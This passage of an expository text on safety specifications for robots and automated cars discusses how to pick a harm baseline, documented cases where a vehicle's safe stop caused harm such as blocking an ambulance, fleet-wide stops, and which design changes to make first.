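The engineer needs to do the subtraction separately for each person. Suppose an expert burglar can open a certain lock 90% of the time, with or without advice from a chatbot, while a novice succeeds 1% of the time alone and 40% with advice. If the engineer subtracts the worst case without the chatbot from the worst case with it, the answer is 90% − 90% = 0, and the chatbot appears harmless. Comparing each person's success rate with and without advice shows that the chatbot adds 39 percentage points for the novice.

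The comparison requires a model of what the same person would have done without the system, which nobody can observe directly. It can also hide a transfer of risk from one person to another. A robot car that saves one cyclist and kills another leaves the total number of deaths unchanged, so the engineer may want a separate limit on the risk to each person.

Ammann doesn't define "nothing", and the definition can decide whether a system passes. For a car on a highway, it could mean sending no new commands, braking to a stop or never having left the garage. Suppose a hospital has replaced its night porters with robots that carry blood, and the chance of serious harm on a given night is 4%. If someone switched the robots off, blood would arrive late and the chance would rise to 5%, so the robots look like an improvement. But the chance was 1% with last year's porters, so replacing them with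 robots has increased the risk.

Switching the system off is an especially poor baseline, because the outcome of doing so gets worse as people come to depend on the system. If a hospital dismisses its last porter, switching off its robots does more harm, so a specification that compares the robots with that outcome becomes easier to meet. The engineer should therefore set a fixed baseline before deployment, and the arrangement that the system replaces is usually a good choice.

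### When stopping causes harm

Most of these remedies rely on the robot being able to stop safely. Designers of automated cars make a similar assumption when they program a car to slow down, pull over or stop whenever it can't continue safely, which they call reaching a *minimal risk condition*. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, collected public reports of cases where this went wrong:

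- In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and blocked traffic.
- During severe weather in Austin, several cars pulled over where they partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.
- In 2026, a car stopped in the road near a mass shooting in Austin and obstructed an ambulance crew on its way there.

Driving on can be worse than stopping. Tandon and colleagues also list a case in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and an automated car then dragged the pedestrian along the road.

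They acknowledge that their list is a small sample and that incident reporting is inconsistent. The list can't show how often stopping causes harm or how many crashes it prevents. But a few cases are enough to disprove the assumption that stopping is always safe. A collision proof can be correct even when the car blocks an ambulance, because the proof counts only collisions as failures.

The engineer can count blocking a road as a failure and choose a fallback that suits the location. Inala and colleagues did this in simulation by marking an intersection as a no-stop zone. The robot car's fallback there was to drive through and brake on the far side. It never stopped in the intersection, had no collisions, and took slightly longer to reach its goal. But a fallback like this requires clear road ahead, so the car must stay out of the intersection in some situations where a fallback of simply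 stopping would have let it enter.

A proof about one car is also little help when a whole fleet stops at once. Tandon and colleagues describe a company with 70 remote operators on duty at any time. If a power cut stopped 210 cars and each needed three minutes of an operator's attention, the last cars would block the road for nine minutes. The engineer has to test the fallback with many cars stopped as well as with one.

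### What to change first

When no action can be proven safe, an engineer should first check whether the specification can be met, because no other change helps if it can't. For example, a hospital robot can't guarantee that it will never touch anyone if people can outrun it, but it can guarantee that it will never hit anyone while moving. The people at risk should have a say in which contacts no longer count as violations, because the engineer could otherwise meet the specification by excluding contacts that injure people.

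The next step is to change the system. Better brakes, softer surfaces and lower speeds protect people whether or not they behave as expected. The step after that is to change the setting or schedule, for example with a wider corridor, a separate elevator or a shift when the building is nearly empty. These changes take money or time, but anyone can check that they are in place.

Engineers should relax the bound on human behavior only as a last resort. Lowering the assumed maximum walking speed from 2 meters a second to 1 takes no effort and immediately enlarges the safe set, but the people in the corridor can still run. The engineer should lower it only with evidence that they don't run and a plan for when someone does.

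The hospital should decline to deploy the robot if it still can't do useful work, has no safe place to stop, or would cause more harm than the porters it replaces. It should also decline if recordings already show people breaking the bound the proof depends on. The hospital may still be able to use the robot in a locked basement corridor, where it would meet only staff who have agreed to work beside it.
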